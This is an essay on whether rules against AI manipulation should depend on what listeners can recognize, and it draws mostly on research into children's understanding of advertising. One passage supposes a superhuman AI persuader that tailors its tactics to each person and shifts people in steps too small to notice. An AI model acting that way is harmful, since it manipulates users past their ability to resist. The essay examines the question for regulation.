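# Should rules against AI manipulation depend on what the listener can recognize?

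## What would it mean to judge manipulation by what the listener can recognize?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, while leaving them able to refuse. Examples include advertising, preaching, campaigning for office and pleading for a later bedtime. Most societies leave adults to handle most persuasion on their own, assuming that they can recognize a sales pitch. Many legal systems make an exception for young children, treating advertising to them differently because they often don't realize that someone is trying to sell them something. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now persuade people too, and lawmakers and developers have to decide which of the models' methods to forbid.

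One approach extends the reasoning about children to everyone and treats influence as acceptable if the listener can recognize it for what it is. Under such a rule, called a listener-relative norm, the same message may be lawful for one listener and unlawful for another. A persuader-side norm instead judges influence by the persuader's aims and methods, regardless of what the listener recognizes.

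Suppose a free phone game stars an animated fox. After ten minutes of play, the fox turns to the screen, ears down, and says that his friends are stuck in the ice castle and he can't reach them alone. A button under him opens the castle for $4.99. The price is on the button, the castle exists, and it is about as much fun as the scene suggests. Advertisers have long used characters this way. The University of Oregon's *The Development of Persuasion Knowledge*, a set of teaching notes, lists animated characters alongside celebrities as advertising spokespersons. Three members of one family get the same scene: a five-year-old girl, her father, and her aunt, who designs in-game purchases for a living. The girl sees a friend in trouble, while her father and aunt see an advertisement. Her aunt also understands why the studio put it after ten minutes of play instead of two.

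A regulator applying a listener-relative norm might forbid the scene for the girl and allow it for the two adults. Under a persuader-side norm, the regulator judges the studio's aim and methods, so the verdict is the same for the whole family.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Writers disagree about whether "persuasion" includes threats or only honest argument. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, take a position between the two. They define persuasion as influence on belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which uses irresistible incentives. They distinguish rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely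 to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three rough families. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason. According to an influential version of this view, the covertness thesis, influence counts as manipulation only if it stays hidden from the person influenced. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, where the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The third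 treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail.

Each of these accounts bears on the fox example. The father forms no false belief, so nobody has deceived him. His daughter probably does form one, since she thinks a creature is waiting for her. Her pity for a drawing might count as a faulty emotion on the trickery account, though adults pay to see animated films that make them feel sorry for drawings.

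It is hard to define manipulation without referring to the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues quote an earlier account on which the manipulator works "intentionally and covertly", then leave both adverbs out of their own definition. Theirs depends on method and likely effect, which makes it close to a persuader-side norm. But whether a line of dialogue is likely to degrade a decision depends on who is deciding, and the fox's plea may well degrade the girl's decision and hardly affect her aunt's. A definition that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 handles this better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, he counted influence as manipulation when it works by deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness" of the target. "Supposed" means that the manipulator only has to believe the weakness is there. A studio that wrote the scene because it believed small children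 can't refuse a sad animal is attempting manipulation even when the aunt is holding the phone. So a persuader-side norm can take children's weaknesses into account without making the verdict depend on whether a particular recipient saw through the scene.

### Did recognize, could have recognized, or belongs to a group that could

"What the listener can recognize" has at least three readings, and they give different verdicts on the fox.

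On the most literal reading, the test is whether this particular person recognized the influence on this occasion. If the father is half asleep on a train and taps the button before he registers what it is, he has the same complaint as his daughter. This reading reflects what actually happened, but it gives the studio no guidance, because the studio can't know in advance which players will be tired.

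A more forgiving test is whether the person could have recognized the influence with reasonable effort. By this test the father has no complaint, since a second's thought would have been enough. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum include a similar idea in their version of the covertness thesis, which defines hidden influence as influence that people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". But it is hard to say what knowledge that effort may draw on. Suppose the studio tried forty versions of the fox on its players and kept the one that sold best. The father couldn't learn that from looking at the screen, but the aunt would guess it at once, having done the same thing herself. Does reasonable effort include reading up on how game studios work? The question hardly matters for the girl, who couldn't recognize the influence however hard she tried.

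The remaining option is to base the rule on a reference listener, a typical member of a group such as the average consumer or an ordinary child, and to treat everyone in the group accordingly. A studio can plan around this, but the rule will be wrong for some individuals, since some five-year-olds are sharp and some adults are not. The typical adult in the rule may also be more worldly than the typical adult in the population. *A closer investigation of dispositional persuasion knowledge of sponsored content* sorted consumers by their understanding of tactics, their awareness of effects on themselves and their scepticism into four groups, the largest of which the researchers called the Naïve. The study covered only sponsored content, which is paid brand messages inside entertainment or news that advertisers design to blend in. It does not show that most adults would miss an ordinary commercial,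 though the fox is much closer to sponsored content.

### Defining manipulation, or setting how much care a persuader owes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of how to tell when and why it is wrong. What a listener can recognize could bear on either question.

If the definition of manipulation depends on recognition, then the fox manipulates the girl but not her aunt, although the studio did the same thing to both. Some people will find that natural, just as the same joke can offend one guest and amuse another. But it also follows that a person can't be manipulated by anything she sees through, whereas most people call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. Manipulation could also disappear without any persuader behaving better, if the public learned all the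 tricks. The definition could also cover too much. If any influence that a five-year-old can't recognize is manipulation, and manipulation is always wrong, then a dentist who chats about dinosaurs while reaching for the drill does wrong, which few people would accept. The encyclopedia gives a similar warning against defining manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion and then condemning all of it.

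The alternative is to leave the definition of manipulation alone and use what the listener can recognize to decide how much care the persuader owes. Similarly, drivers should take more care near a school, and explaining why doesn't require a new definition of speeding. The studio might then have to drop the plea from games for small children, send the purchase to a parent, or explain the offer in words the girl understands. It would owe the aunt very little. Someone who defines manipulation entirely from the persuader's side can accept all of this, so this use of recognition is easier to defend than making it part of the definition. But the duty of care needs some account of the harm it is supposed to prevent. Otherwise a listener's ignorance becomes a reason for caution about any influence at all, including the dentist's.

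### How people learn to see a pitch as a pitch

Either use needs a theory of how people come to recognize influence. The standard one comes from Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). The two consumer researchers complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what they called persuasion knowledge, which is ordinary people's beliefs about who tries to influence them, why, by what tactics, and how to respond.

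*The Washing Knowledge Model*, a paper by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems on how customers come to suspect companies of faking good causes, describes the parts of the original model. It has a persuader, whom Friestad and Wright call the agent, and a target. The agent does something the target can observe, such as putting a sad fox on a screen, and the target interprets it. The "persuasion attempt" is this interpretation rather than the message itself, so one attempt can span several messages. The father, for example, may see the free download, yesterday's notification and today's plea as a single campaign to get five dollars out of him. The target then responds. The model's term for this is "coping", which includes going along as well as refusing, because targets have their own goals.

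The target draws on three kinds of knowledge to interpret and respond to a persuasion attempt. Topic knowledge is about the thing on offer, such as what the castle costs and whether it is any good. Agent knowledge is about the persuader's motives and expertise. Persuasion knowledge, according to *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying*, includes beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, about whether those tactics work and are fair, and about one's own aims and methods in dealing with them. The studio has three matching kinds, with knowledge of its players in place of agent knowledge.

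The girl's position looks different once we separate the three kinds of knowledge. Her topic knowledge may be the best in the family, since she can name all the fox's friends. She also has plenty of beliefs about the persuader, but they are all about the fox and not the studio, so she is judging the wrong party. Her father knows the studio is the persuader and has a rough idea of its method.

People acquire persuasion knowledge by encountering tactics and gradually coming to see them as tactics. Friestad and Wright called this shift a change of meaning. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a hygiene grade. A reader who has never considered why a business might leave things out takes the gap for an oversight or a glitch, while another reader of the same page who has considered it may see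 something nefarious.

Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, managed to produce a change of meaning with one line of small print. They started from an odd finding, that asking people whether they will do something makes them likelier to do it. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Steven Sherman, 31% of people whom he had first asked to predict whether they would volunteer three hours to the American Cancer Society later agreed to do so, against 4% of people who had made no prediction. Williams and colleagues suspected that such questions work because nobody takes them for persuasion. They asked marketing undergraduates how likely they were to floss in the coming week, and a week later asked how often they had flossed:

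| What the students saw | Reported flossing in the week |
|---|---|
| No question about flossing | 6.41 times |
| The question alone | 10.00 times |
| The question, with the American Dental Association as sponsor | 8.30 times |
| The question, with an invented trade group of dental manufacturers as sponsor | 1.75 times |

In a separate test, other participants rated how much such questions seemed like attempts to persuade them. The average was 2.43 out of 7 for a bare question and 5.89 for one with a self-interested sponsor. A parallel question about eating fatty foods showed the same pattern, but weaker. The bare question cut consumption from 4.33 times a week to 1.95, while the question from a supposed fruit growers' association left it at 3.74, which was not reliably different from the rate among students who got no question.

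The flossing results call for some caution. They are self-reports from 205 students spread over six versions of the question, and a fall to 1.75 is a large effect for a sponsor's name. Still, the direction fits the model well, since the same question drew a different response when the sponsor changed. The participants were marketing students, yet the plain question influenced them without their recognizing it. This is a problem for any rule that depends on recognition alone, because it is hard to imagine a regulator wanting to ban that question.

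The model also bears on the choice between "did recognize" and "could have recognized". Nielsen and colleagues explain that researchers measure persuasion knowledge in two ways. Dispositional measures capture the general understanding a person has built up over a lifetime, while situational measures capture what a particular message brings to mind at the time. A regulator can learn something about what people could recognize from a dispositional survey. The survey can't show what they did recognize, because someone may know all about in-game purchases and still not have that knowledge in mind at eleven at night.

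### What the model still lacks

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, argue that the field has found many effects but failed to explain them. They suggest turning to dual-process theories, which separate fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Whether recognition takes effort matters a lot for rule-making. Williams and colleagues found that people corrected for a persuasive question only when they had enough spare mental capacity. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* cites research suggesting that people can also use persuasion knowledge automatically and unconsciously. Both may be right, for different tactics or different people. Without a theory, nobody can predict which will hold for a new tactic, such as a chatbot's well-timed compliment.

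Isaac and Calder also think the research is too narrow. It grew up around traditional advertising, which mostly looks like advertising, and they want it to cover content marketing, where the brand's message sits inside material that people seek out for its own sake. Their earlier working paper, *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape* (2023), argued that the model must add what consumers know about marketing through media and the situational cues that bring this knowledge to mind. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the original 1994 model made recognition of persuasive intent a necessary condition, so it explained little about people who never notice that anyone is persuading them. Isaac and Calder think such people may still respond based on loose associations or general beliefs about how media work. That is plausible, but it is more a proposal for research than a result,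 and it leaves the standard theory of recognition weakest for games like the fox's, where the entertainment and the shop are the same thing.

### From noticing to resisting

The word "recognize" covers several achievements, and a person can manage some of them without the others.

- **Noticing the message.** The girl certainly notices the fox. Adults can fail even here, when a brand sits in the background of a film.
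- **Identifying the source.** The source is the studio. Nothing in the scene points to it.
- **Grasping the intent.** This comes in an easier and a harder form. Selling intent is the aim of getting someone to buy a product. Persuasive intent is the aim of changing what someone believes, wants or feels. A child might work out that somebody would like her to press the button, and still not suspect that somebody wants her to feel guilty about the fox's friends.
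- **Identifying the tactic.** The father could say "they're using a cute animal". The aunt could explain the ten minutes, which give a player time to grow fond of the fox before he asks for anything.
- **Resisting.** This takes a motive as well as knowledge.

People most often confuse the last step, resistance, with the earlier ones. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* says that detecting a tactic changes what the message means, which may then lead to resistance. But the aunt may recognize the pitch and still buy the castle, because her niece is in tears or because she admires the workmanship. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly submit to persuasion from coaches and weight-management services. The aunt may also miss the pitch and refuse because she doesn't like foxes, so her decision doesn't prove whether she recognized it.

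A rule's effect depends mostly on which of these steps it requires the listener to recognize. A disclosure, which is a label or statement that a message is advertising, persuasion or AI-generated, helps mainly with source and intent. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* gives the example of a paid influencer. Followers who know about the payment may question the recommendation, while those who don't may go by the influencer's looks or popularity. The word "advertisement" above the fox would help the father in the same way, but it would tell him nothing about the ten minutes. If the law required that listeners be able to identify the tactic, a large share of ordinary advertising to adults would fail the test. A legislature that wrote "recognize" into a statute without specifying the step would leave that choice to the courts.

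### Why children and superhuman persuaders raise the same question

A superhuman persuader is a system that changes minds more reliably than the best human persuaders under comparable conditions. Facing one, the father could be roughly where his daughter is now, aware of a friendly voice but wrong about its purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons to think that AI persuasion is hard to spot even when the system is not superhuman. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long acquaintance it can move someone in steps too small to notice. Humans review very few of these conversations. Friestad and Wright's model suggests a further difficulty, though they were writing about salespeople and television. People learn to recognize tactics through repeated exposure, and a system that tailors its approach to one person on one evening gives the public little to learn from.

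The comparison with children is limited. The girl will grow up, and by fifteen she will recognize much of what she misses at five. Until then her father can watch for her, so a rule can require the studio to go through him. If the aunt can't recognize a system's methods either, no better-informed listener can stand in for anyone. A definition of manipulation that depended on whether the listener could recognize the method would then cover everything the system achieved by such methods, including beneficial results such as getting people to floss. If recognition determined only the duty of care, the system's maker would owe every adult about what the fox's studio owes a five-year-old.

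## At what age do children understand that someone is trying to persuade them?

Researchers have been trying since the early 1970s to find the age at which children understand advertising, and their answers range from two to over twelve. One reason is that they have tested different abilities, from noticing that a commercial has interrupted the cartoon to understanding selling intent, persuasive intent and particular tactics. The results also depend on how children are asked, since the same children can seem to understand much more when they only have to point at a picture than when they are interviewed.

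### Telling an advertisement from a programme

Children learn to spot television commercials early, and researchers can test this without asking them to explain anything. *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* (Ali, 2008), a doctoral thesis, reviews the older experiments and adds new ones. In one older experiment, Stutts, Vance and Hudleson (1981) showed children a six-minute Bugs Bunny cartoon with a commercial for a milk drink in the middle, and asked them to keep a hand on a red square while the commercial played. Five- and seven-year-olds could do this, but three-year-olds couldn't. Levin, Petros and Petrella (1982) asked children to speak up whenever a commercial came on. Even their three-year-olds did better than chance, and their five-year-olds were right 80% of the time.

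Few of these children could have said what a commercial was. Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus (1998) found that 90% of children aged five to eight could tell commercials from programmes, but only 8% of the five- and six-year-olds could describe the difference. The same gap appears in Rossiter's interviews with American schoolboys, reported in *Children's Susceptibility to Television Advertising* (1974). About a quarter of his first-graders, who would have been six or seven, gave no sign of distinguishing commercials from programmes. By the hand-on-the-square standard, most of them should have been able to do so before they started school.

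Young children seem to recognise commercials by how they look and sound. This works well on television, where most of the commercials in these experiments differed clearly in style from the programmes around them, as Ali points out.

### Grasping that someone wants to sell something

Rossiter's interviews remain one of the most informative sources on children's understanding of selling intent. They were part of a project that the marketing scholar Thomas Robertson led at the Wharton School, and later writers usually cite them as Robertson and Rossiter (1974). A week before Christmas 1972, when toy advertising was near its peak, interviewers questioned 289 boys from Catholic schools in the Philadelphia area. They asked what a television commercial is, why television shows commercials, and what commercials "try to get you to do". If a boy said he didn't know, they kept probing until they were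 sure he meant it. Three graduate students then coded the transcripts without being told the boys' identities.

| What the boy's answers showed | First grade (92 boys) | Third grade (101) | Fifth grade (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some persuasive purpose | 52% | 87% | 99% |
| Persuasion as the seller's own aim | 15% | 24% | 32% |
| An advertiser or company as the source | 3% | 17% | 36% |
| Specific tricks of staging or wording | 2% | 8% | 22% |

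The top row includes boys who described only the effect on themselves, such as one who said, "They make you buy toys or something like that." The second row includes only boys who described advertising from the seller's point of view, such as one who said an advertisement was "trying to persuade people to get what they are trying to sell". The same interviews can therefore support the claim that practically every fifth-grader understands what commercials are for or, by the second row's stricter standard, that two thirds of them don't.

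The higher figure probably overstates how well the boys understood. Asking what commercials try to get you to do already implies that they try to get you to do something, and "buy toys" is the obvious answer. The coding was also difficult. Across everything the coders judged, all three agreed only 56% of the time, though two of the three nearly always did.

Rossiter called what he measured persuasive intent, but most of the boys in the top row were describing selling intent. Lapierre (2013), in *Development and Persuasion Processing*, notes that researchers have often treated the two as one. He distinguishes them by bias, because persuasion often involves a slanted picture of the product and selling need not. A child can understand that a market trader calling out the price of his apples is trying to sell them, and still learn nothing about slant. The confusion is common enough that *Children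 and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review on the website of the Advertising Association, the British industry's trade body, starts by defining "persuasive intent" and "commercial intent".

Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, set out to measure children's understanding of selling intent and persuasive intent separately. They showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 children, aged from four or five to eleven or twelve, at ten primary schools in Perth, Western Australia. The children answered by choosing pictures and by talking in groups of three or four. Most understood selling intent by the age of seven or eight, and 90% did by eleven or twelve. The group discussions may have helped a little, since children could agree with what a classmate said, but the change appeared at about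 the same age in the picture answers. This is also the largest of the Western samples here, so seven or eight is a reasonable estimate for when most children understand that a television commercial is there to sell.

### Pictures instead of words

Some researchers think even seven or eight is too late an estimate, because small children know things they can't put into words. Donohue, Henke and Donohue (1980) therefore let children answer by pointing. They showed children a cereal commercial, asked what the character in it wanted them to do, and had them choose between a picture of a shopping scene and one of a child watching television. About three quarters of the two- and three-year-olds pointed to the shopping scene, as did nearly all the six-year-olds. Writers who think very young children understand advertising have cited this experiment ever since.

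Carole Macklin got a similar result in 1985 with thirty children aged three to five. She then made the task harder by adding two more pictures, one of which also showed the product. Two years later, she made it harder by letting children walk to one of three play areas (a pretend shop, a kitchen or a hot dog stand). Ballard-Campbell (1983) used toy commercials and put the toy in all three photographs children could choose from. A comparison with blind guessing shows that most of the early success disappeared. The figures come from Ali, who also calculated the odds for the last two rows.

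| Test | Age | Made the "correct" choice | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donohue and colleagues, two pictures | 2–3 | about 75% | 50% |
| Macklin, four pictures | preschool | 12% | 25% |
| Macklin, three play areas | 5 | 40% | 33% |
| Ballard-Campbell, three photographs | 4 | about 10% | 33% |
| Ballard-Campbell, three photographs | 6 | about 33% | 33% |
| Ballard-Campbell, three photographs | 8 | about 80% | 33% |
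| Bijmolt and colleagues, three pictures, two of them counted as correct | 5–8 | 69% | 67% |
| Owen and colleagues, four pictures, more than one choice allowed | 7 | 60% | about 50% |

In Macklin's original two-picture test, and by Ali's account in Donohue's too, the cereal packet appeared only in the shopping scene, so a toddler could have chosen that scene just by matching the packets. Nobody checked whether children simply liked the shopping scene more, and in Macklin's version the other picture showed a child staring blankly at a television. Such preferences could also hide understanding. When preschoolers choose the shop half as often as guessing would predict, the other pictures may have been more attractive, and a child who understood might still have pointed to the one she liked.

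The best evidence for testing children with pictures comes from Owen, Auty and colleagues (2007), in *Children's understanding of advertising*, who questioned 136 children aged seven and ten. They first asked what advertising was for, then showed drawings of possible answers. One drawing showed a child shaking coins out of a piggy bank to buy the product. Only 19% of the seven-year-olds mentioned persuasion in words, but 60% pointed to the piggy bank. The researchers concluded that seven-year-olds have an implicit understanding that they can't put into words. Ali replies that the children could choose as many drawings as they liked and seem to have picked about two of the four on average, in which case half of them would have chosen the piggy bank by chance.

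Ali's own experiments added a control group, which the earlier ones had lacked. Children aged four to nine in Britain and Indonesia watched either a commercial or part of an ordinary programme, then showed where it "wanted" a doll to go by pointing to one of five model settings, including a shop, a kitchen and a garden. If the children who had seen the commercial chose the shop no more often than the others, the commercial was presumably not the reason for their choice. The younger children showed no awareness of what advertising is for, and Ali put the change at about seven or eight, the same age found in interview studies. The test is a little strange, since a food company also wants children in the kitchen, eating the food. But Ballard-Campbell found a similar pattern. When he asked the children to explain as well as to point, fewer than a tenth of the four-year-olds, a fifth of the six-year-olds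 and three quarters of the eight-year-olds showed understanding, only slightly below their scores with the photographs. Better picture tests have mostly produced results closer to those from interviews, and they contradict the claim that two-year-olds understand advertising.

### Grasping that someone wants to change your mind

Children understand persuasive intent later than selling intent in every comparison that separates the two. In the Perth study, Carter and colleagues found that 90% of the oldest children understood selling intent, but only 40% understood persuasive intent.

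Few younger children mention persuasion when interviewed without hints, either. Oates, Blades and Gunter (2002) showed children of six, eight and ten a cartoon with commercials for unfamiliar products, and the next day asked them open questions about what the commercials were for. None of the six-year-olds, a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds mentioned persuasion. The rest said commercials were meant to inform people, entertain them or provide a break, or had no answer. Ward, Wackman and Wartella had found much the same pattern in 1977. Ali also describes a multiple-choice survey of 1,800 Chinese children by Chan and McNeal (2006), in which children got more than half of the answers right on every question only after the age of eight. The multiple-choice format raised the scores, partly because a child had a 20% to 40% chance of guessing each answer correctly.

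Ballard-Campbell's eight-year-olds did three times as well as those of Oates and her colleagues, although both groups had to explain themselves in words. Ballard-Campbell's group had already seen a photograph of a mother and child buying the toy, which gave them a strong hint. He may also have accepted answers about buying that Oates and her colleagues would have put in another category. Both figures are valid, but they measure what eight-year-olds can say with different amounts of help.

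A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how adults would do. An adult asked what commercials are for may well say only "to sell things", despite knowing plenty about how they work on his feelings. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2010) therefore compared children with adults. In *Children's ability to identify search engine advertisements in China and the UK*, Fu (2019) summarizes the evidence as showing that children recognize television advertising about as well as adults by around age ten, but at twelve still understand persuasive intent less well than adults. So the low scores among older children can't all be the result of asking for more than adults would say.

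### Recognizing the tactic

Children take longest to recognize particular tactics. Only 22% of the fifth-grade boys in Rossiter's table could point to a specific piece of staging or wording. One boy who could do this objected to the commercials for G.I. Joe, a toy soldier, because they showed a stream running through a backyard and "nobody here has that kind of terrain". Ali reports the usual view that knowledge of advertising tactics doesn't generally appear until about age twelve.

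Children become suspicious of advertising well before that. In discussion groups that Oates, Blades and colleagues ran in 2003, eight-year-olds were growing critical of advertisements, especially if a product had let them down, and ten-year-olds tended to disbelieve advertisements in general. A boy in Rossiter's research had owned a toy plane, supposedly made of unbreakable metal, that broke in half when it hit the ground. The experience taught him something useful about commercials, but not necessarily how the commercial had made the plane look so sturdy.

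Children also have difficulty with small print and stock phrases. Atkin and Gibson (1978) asked children aged four to seven about the line "part of a balanced breakfast", which American cereal commercials used for years. Fewer than a third understood it, and some took it to mean that breakfast would be incomplete without the cereal.

These examples all concern claims that a child could eventually check, but much advertising to children makes no such claims. Lapierre cites a Dutch analysis of 131 children's commercials by Buijzen and Valkenburg (2002), in which 58% used play to appeal to children, 39% used action or adventure, 30% used fun, and none argued from the product's qualities or convenience. The tactic is to show the product with friends, music and a beloved character so that children associate it with pleasure. It is much harder for a boy to find out that he likes a cereal because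 of the tiger on the box than to find out that a toy plane breaks. Researchers will learn little about whether children notice this kind of influence from interviews that reward them for catching exaggerations.

### What children know about other minds

The standard explanation for these ages was long that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into stages. On this account, children younger than about seven see things from their own point of view and have trouble imagining the advertiser's. From seven to eleven they can reason about concrete matters, and from about twelve they can reason abstractly and criticize a message as adults do. A related theory by Deborah Roedder divides childhood at the same ages but explains the differences by memory. In her view, children between seven and eleven have the relevant knowledge but need a prompt to retrieve it, and by twelve they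 can retrieve it without one. Her theory fits the effect of question format fairly well, since a picture or a leading question is a prompt of this kind.

Developmental psychologists have largely given up Piaget's stages. According to Lapierre, Louis Moses and Dare Baldwin argued in 2005 that advertising researchers had no good reason to keep using them and should turn to newer work, including research on theory of mind. Theory of mind is a person's understanding that people have beliefs, desires and intentions, which may differ from her own and from the facts. In the classic test, a child watches a puppet put a marble in a basket and leave. A second puppet moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where the first puppet will look for it. Most children answer correctly by four or five, which means they know a belief can be false.

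Theory-of-mind research predicts that five-year-olds have the basic concepts they need to grasp persuasive intent, because they should be able to understand that somebody might want to give them a false belief or a new desire. Most children don't mention persuasive intent in interviews until several years later.

There is some evidence for this early competence. Young (2000) showed children aged four to nine commercials with alternative endings and asked which one belonged on television. Four- and five-year-olds chose a funny ending that made the product look bad. Five- to six-year-olds already preferred an ending with praise for the product, and fewer than 10% of seven- and eight-year-olds chose the funny one. By then they evidently knew that commercials make products look good, whether or not they could explain why.

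Pine and Veasey (2003), in *Conceptualising and assessing young children's knowledge of television advertising*, told 73 English children aged four to ten a story about a teacher who would let one pupil look after a baby rabbit. They asked the children what they would tell the teacher about themselves. Only 8 of the 30 four- and five-year-olds said something good about themselves, and most of the others said something irrelevant, such as that they had two brothers. Among six- and seven-year-olds, 12 out of 17 said something good about themselves. But when the researchers read out a girl's statement that she was very good at looking after things, all 30 of the youngest children agreed that she would be chosen. Most also saw that a girl who said she forgot to do things would not be chosen.

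Pine and Veasey take this as implicit knowledge of promotion. They draw on the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who holds that children first store much of what they know in a form they can use but can't report, and only gradually convert it into words. Clements and Perner (1994) found support for this idea in a version of the hidden-object test, where children looked at the right place while giving the wrong answer aloud. The rabbit story is weaker evidence. A child who took every statement at face value would also choose the girl who says she is good at looking after things, because she sounds like the best person for the rabbit.

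The tension between theory of mind and the interviews probably has more than one source. Part of it is vocabulary, and part may be the structure of the thought, since "they want me to want it" puts one person's desire inside another's and is more complicated than a puppet's mistaken belief about where a marble is. ChangeLab Solutions' *Child development and interactive marketing* adds that having a concept, working out how it applies and acting on it are separate abilities. The last two depend partly on executive function, the mental skills people use to direct their attention and hold back impulses, and a child can have the concept years before she uses it reliably.

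Missing facts may matter just as much. In the marble test, the experimenter introduces everyone whose mind the child has to think about, but nobody introduces the advertiser to a child watching a commercial. Only 3% of Rossiter's first-graders clearly referred to an advertiser or company behind the commercial, and a child can hardly work out the intentions of someone she doesn't know exists. The picture tests hid this problem because Donohue and his colleagues asked what the character wanted. A three-year-old might answer that sensibly without knowing that a cereal company was involved. The girl with the phone game, who knows about the fox but not the studio, could pass the same kind of test.

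In a study of 79 American children aged six to nine, Lapierre found that those with a less developed theory of mind were less likely to understand why television shows advertisements. The study was small, and a correlation can't show that one ability produces the other, but the result fits the view that understanding minds is necessary, though not sufficient, for recognizing persuasion.

### Eight or twelve

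The ages that come up most often in debates about advertising to children are eight and twelve. In a 2004 research review for the American Psychological Association, Dale Kunkel and colleagues concluded that children come to understand persuasive intent at about eight, and recommended banning television advertising aimed at anyone younger. Pine and Veasey trace Sweden's limit of twelve to *Children and Television Advertising*, Bjurström's 1994 report for the Swedish Consumer Agency. They associate that age with children who distrust advertisers and can judge their messages critically.

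In the Perth results for selling intent alone, most children understood at seven or eight, and nearly all did at eleven or twelve. Which age a rule should use depends on how many children it is allowed to misclassify.

Eight and twelve also correspond to different abilities. Children know that a commercial is there to sell at about eight, and they recognize tactics closer to twelve. Neither age fits the understanding of persuasive intent very well. Ali says that no interview study has found more than half of children under eight giving appropriate answers about it. Rossiter's 52% of first-graders is a narrow exception on his generous count, but his strict count gives 15%, rising to only 32% by fifth grade. Eight is defensible as the age at which children grasp persuasion only if "they make you buy toys" counts as grasping it. Twelve is also hard to defend, because 60% of the oldest children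 in Perth still didn't understand persuasive intent.

Pine and Veasey object to searching for an age at all. They follow the psychologist Robert Siegler, who pictures development as overlapping waves instead of a staircase. A child has several ways of thinking about a problem at once and gradually comes to rely on the better ones. A seven-year-old may see through one commercial and be fooled by the next, so an average over many such children will look like a stage that none of them is in. This is a more convincing description of children than the staircase, but as Pine and Veasey recognize, anyone who writes a rule still has to pick an age.

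### When nothing marks off the pitch

All these ages are based mainly on studies of television commercials, which have a clear beginning and end. Kunkel (1988) made that boundary less clear by showing children aged four to five and seven to eight a cartoon of *The Flintstones* or *The Smurfs*, with cereal commercials starring either the same characters or those from the other show. Both age groups had more trouble telling the commercial from the programme when the characters matched, although children of seven or eight would be expected to do this well.

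Children have even more difficulty recognizing advertisements on web pages. Ali showed British and Indonesian children invented pages and asked them to point to any advertisements. Fewer than a third of the six-year-olds could identify them, though children that age recognize nearly all television commercials. *Children's recognition of advertisements* also reports that young children are far worse at recognizing advertisements on web pages than on television. Fu tested children in China and Britain with 34 invented pages of search results and found that they could recognize most of the advertisements only by the age of twelve. In a separate survey of 404 Chinese children aged five to eleven, most did not understand that companies pay for some search results. Fu suggests that the format causes the difficulty, since paid results appear among the others and look much like them.

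Recognizing an advertisement is the first and easiest ability on television, where most five-year-olds can do it, but on a page of search results it comes about seven years later. The order of the abilities can also change. A ten-year-old may understand that advertisements are meant to sell things and still not realize that she is looking at one. Tests of selling intent miss this because the researcher has already told the child that what she is seeing is a commercial.

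Games with a product built into them were common before smartphones. Weber, Story and Harnack (2006) found them on about two thirds of the forty food and drink brand websites they examined. An influencer's video can also blur the boundary between advertising and entertainment when the person children came to watch is also selling something. With a talking toy or a chatbot, there may be no such boundary. If a toy mentions a snack halfway through a bedtime story, a child has no separate segment or part of a page to identify as an advertisement. To recognize the remark as a pitch, she would have to know that a company might influence what the toy says. Only 36% of the fifth-graders in Rossiter's study clearly referred to a company behind television commercials, which usually show the brand's name.

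## Does recognizing persuasion protect people from it?

A rule that gives persuaders more freedom with listeners who can recognize persuasion assumes that recognizing it helps people resist it. If a ten-year-old knows that a commercial is meant to sell her cereal, but still wants the cereal as much as her five-year-old brother who doesn't know this, her knowledge is a poor reason to protect her less. Researchers have tested this assumption on children since the early 1980s, and recently on thousands of adults talking with chatbots. Recognition helps in some of these tests, mainly when people learn what a persuader wants and have counterarguments of their own, but makes almost no difference in others.

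### Older children know more, and advertising still works on them

The usual argument for protecting young children from advertising is that they don't understand it and are therefore more influenced by it. Plenty of research supports the first claim, but for a long time few people tested the second. In 2006 the media researchers Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper compared research on what children understand at each age with research on how strongly food advertising affects them. If understanding protected children, the effects should have shrunk as they grew up. Nairn's *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2009) quotes their conclusion that the evidence "does not support the widely held belief that younger children are more influenced". Livingstone and Helsper suggested that advertising works on different ages in different ways. For example, a jingle or a cartoon tiger may persuade a small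 child, while a teenager may respond to a good argument instead.

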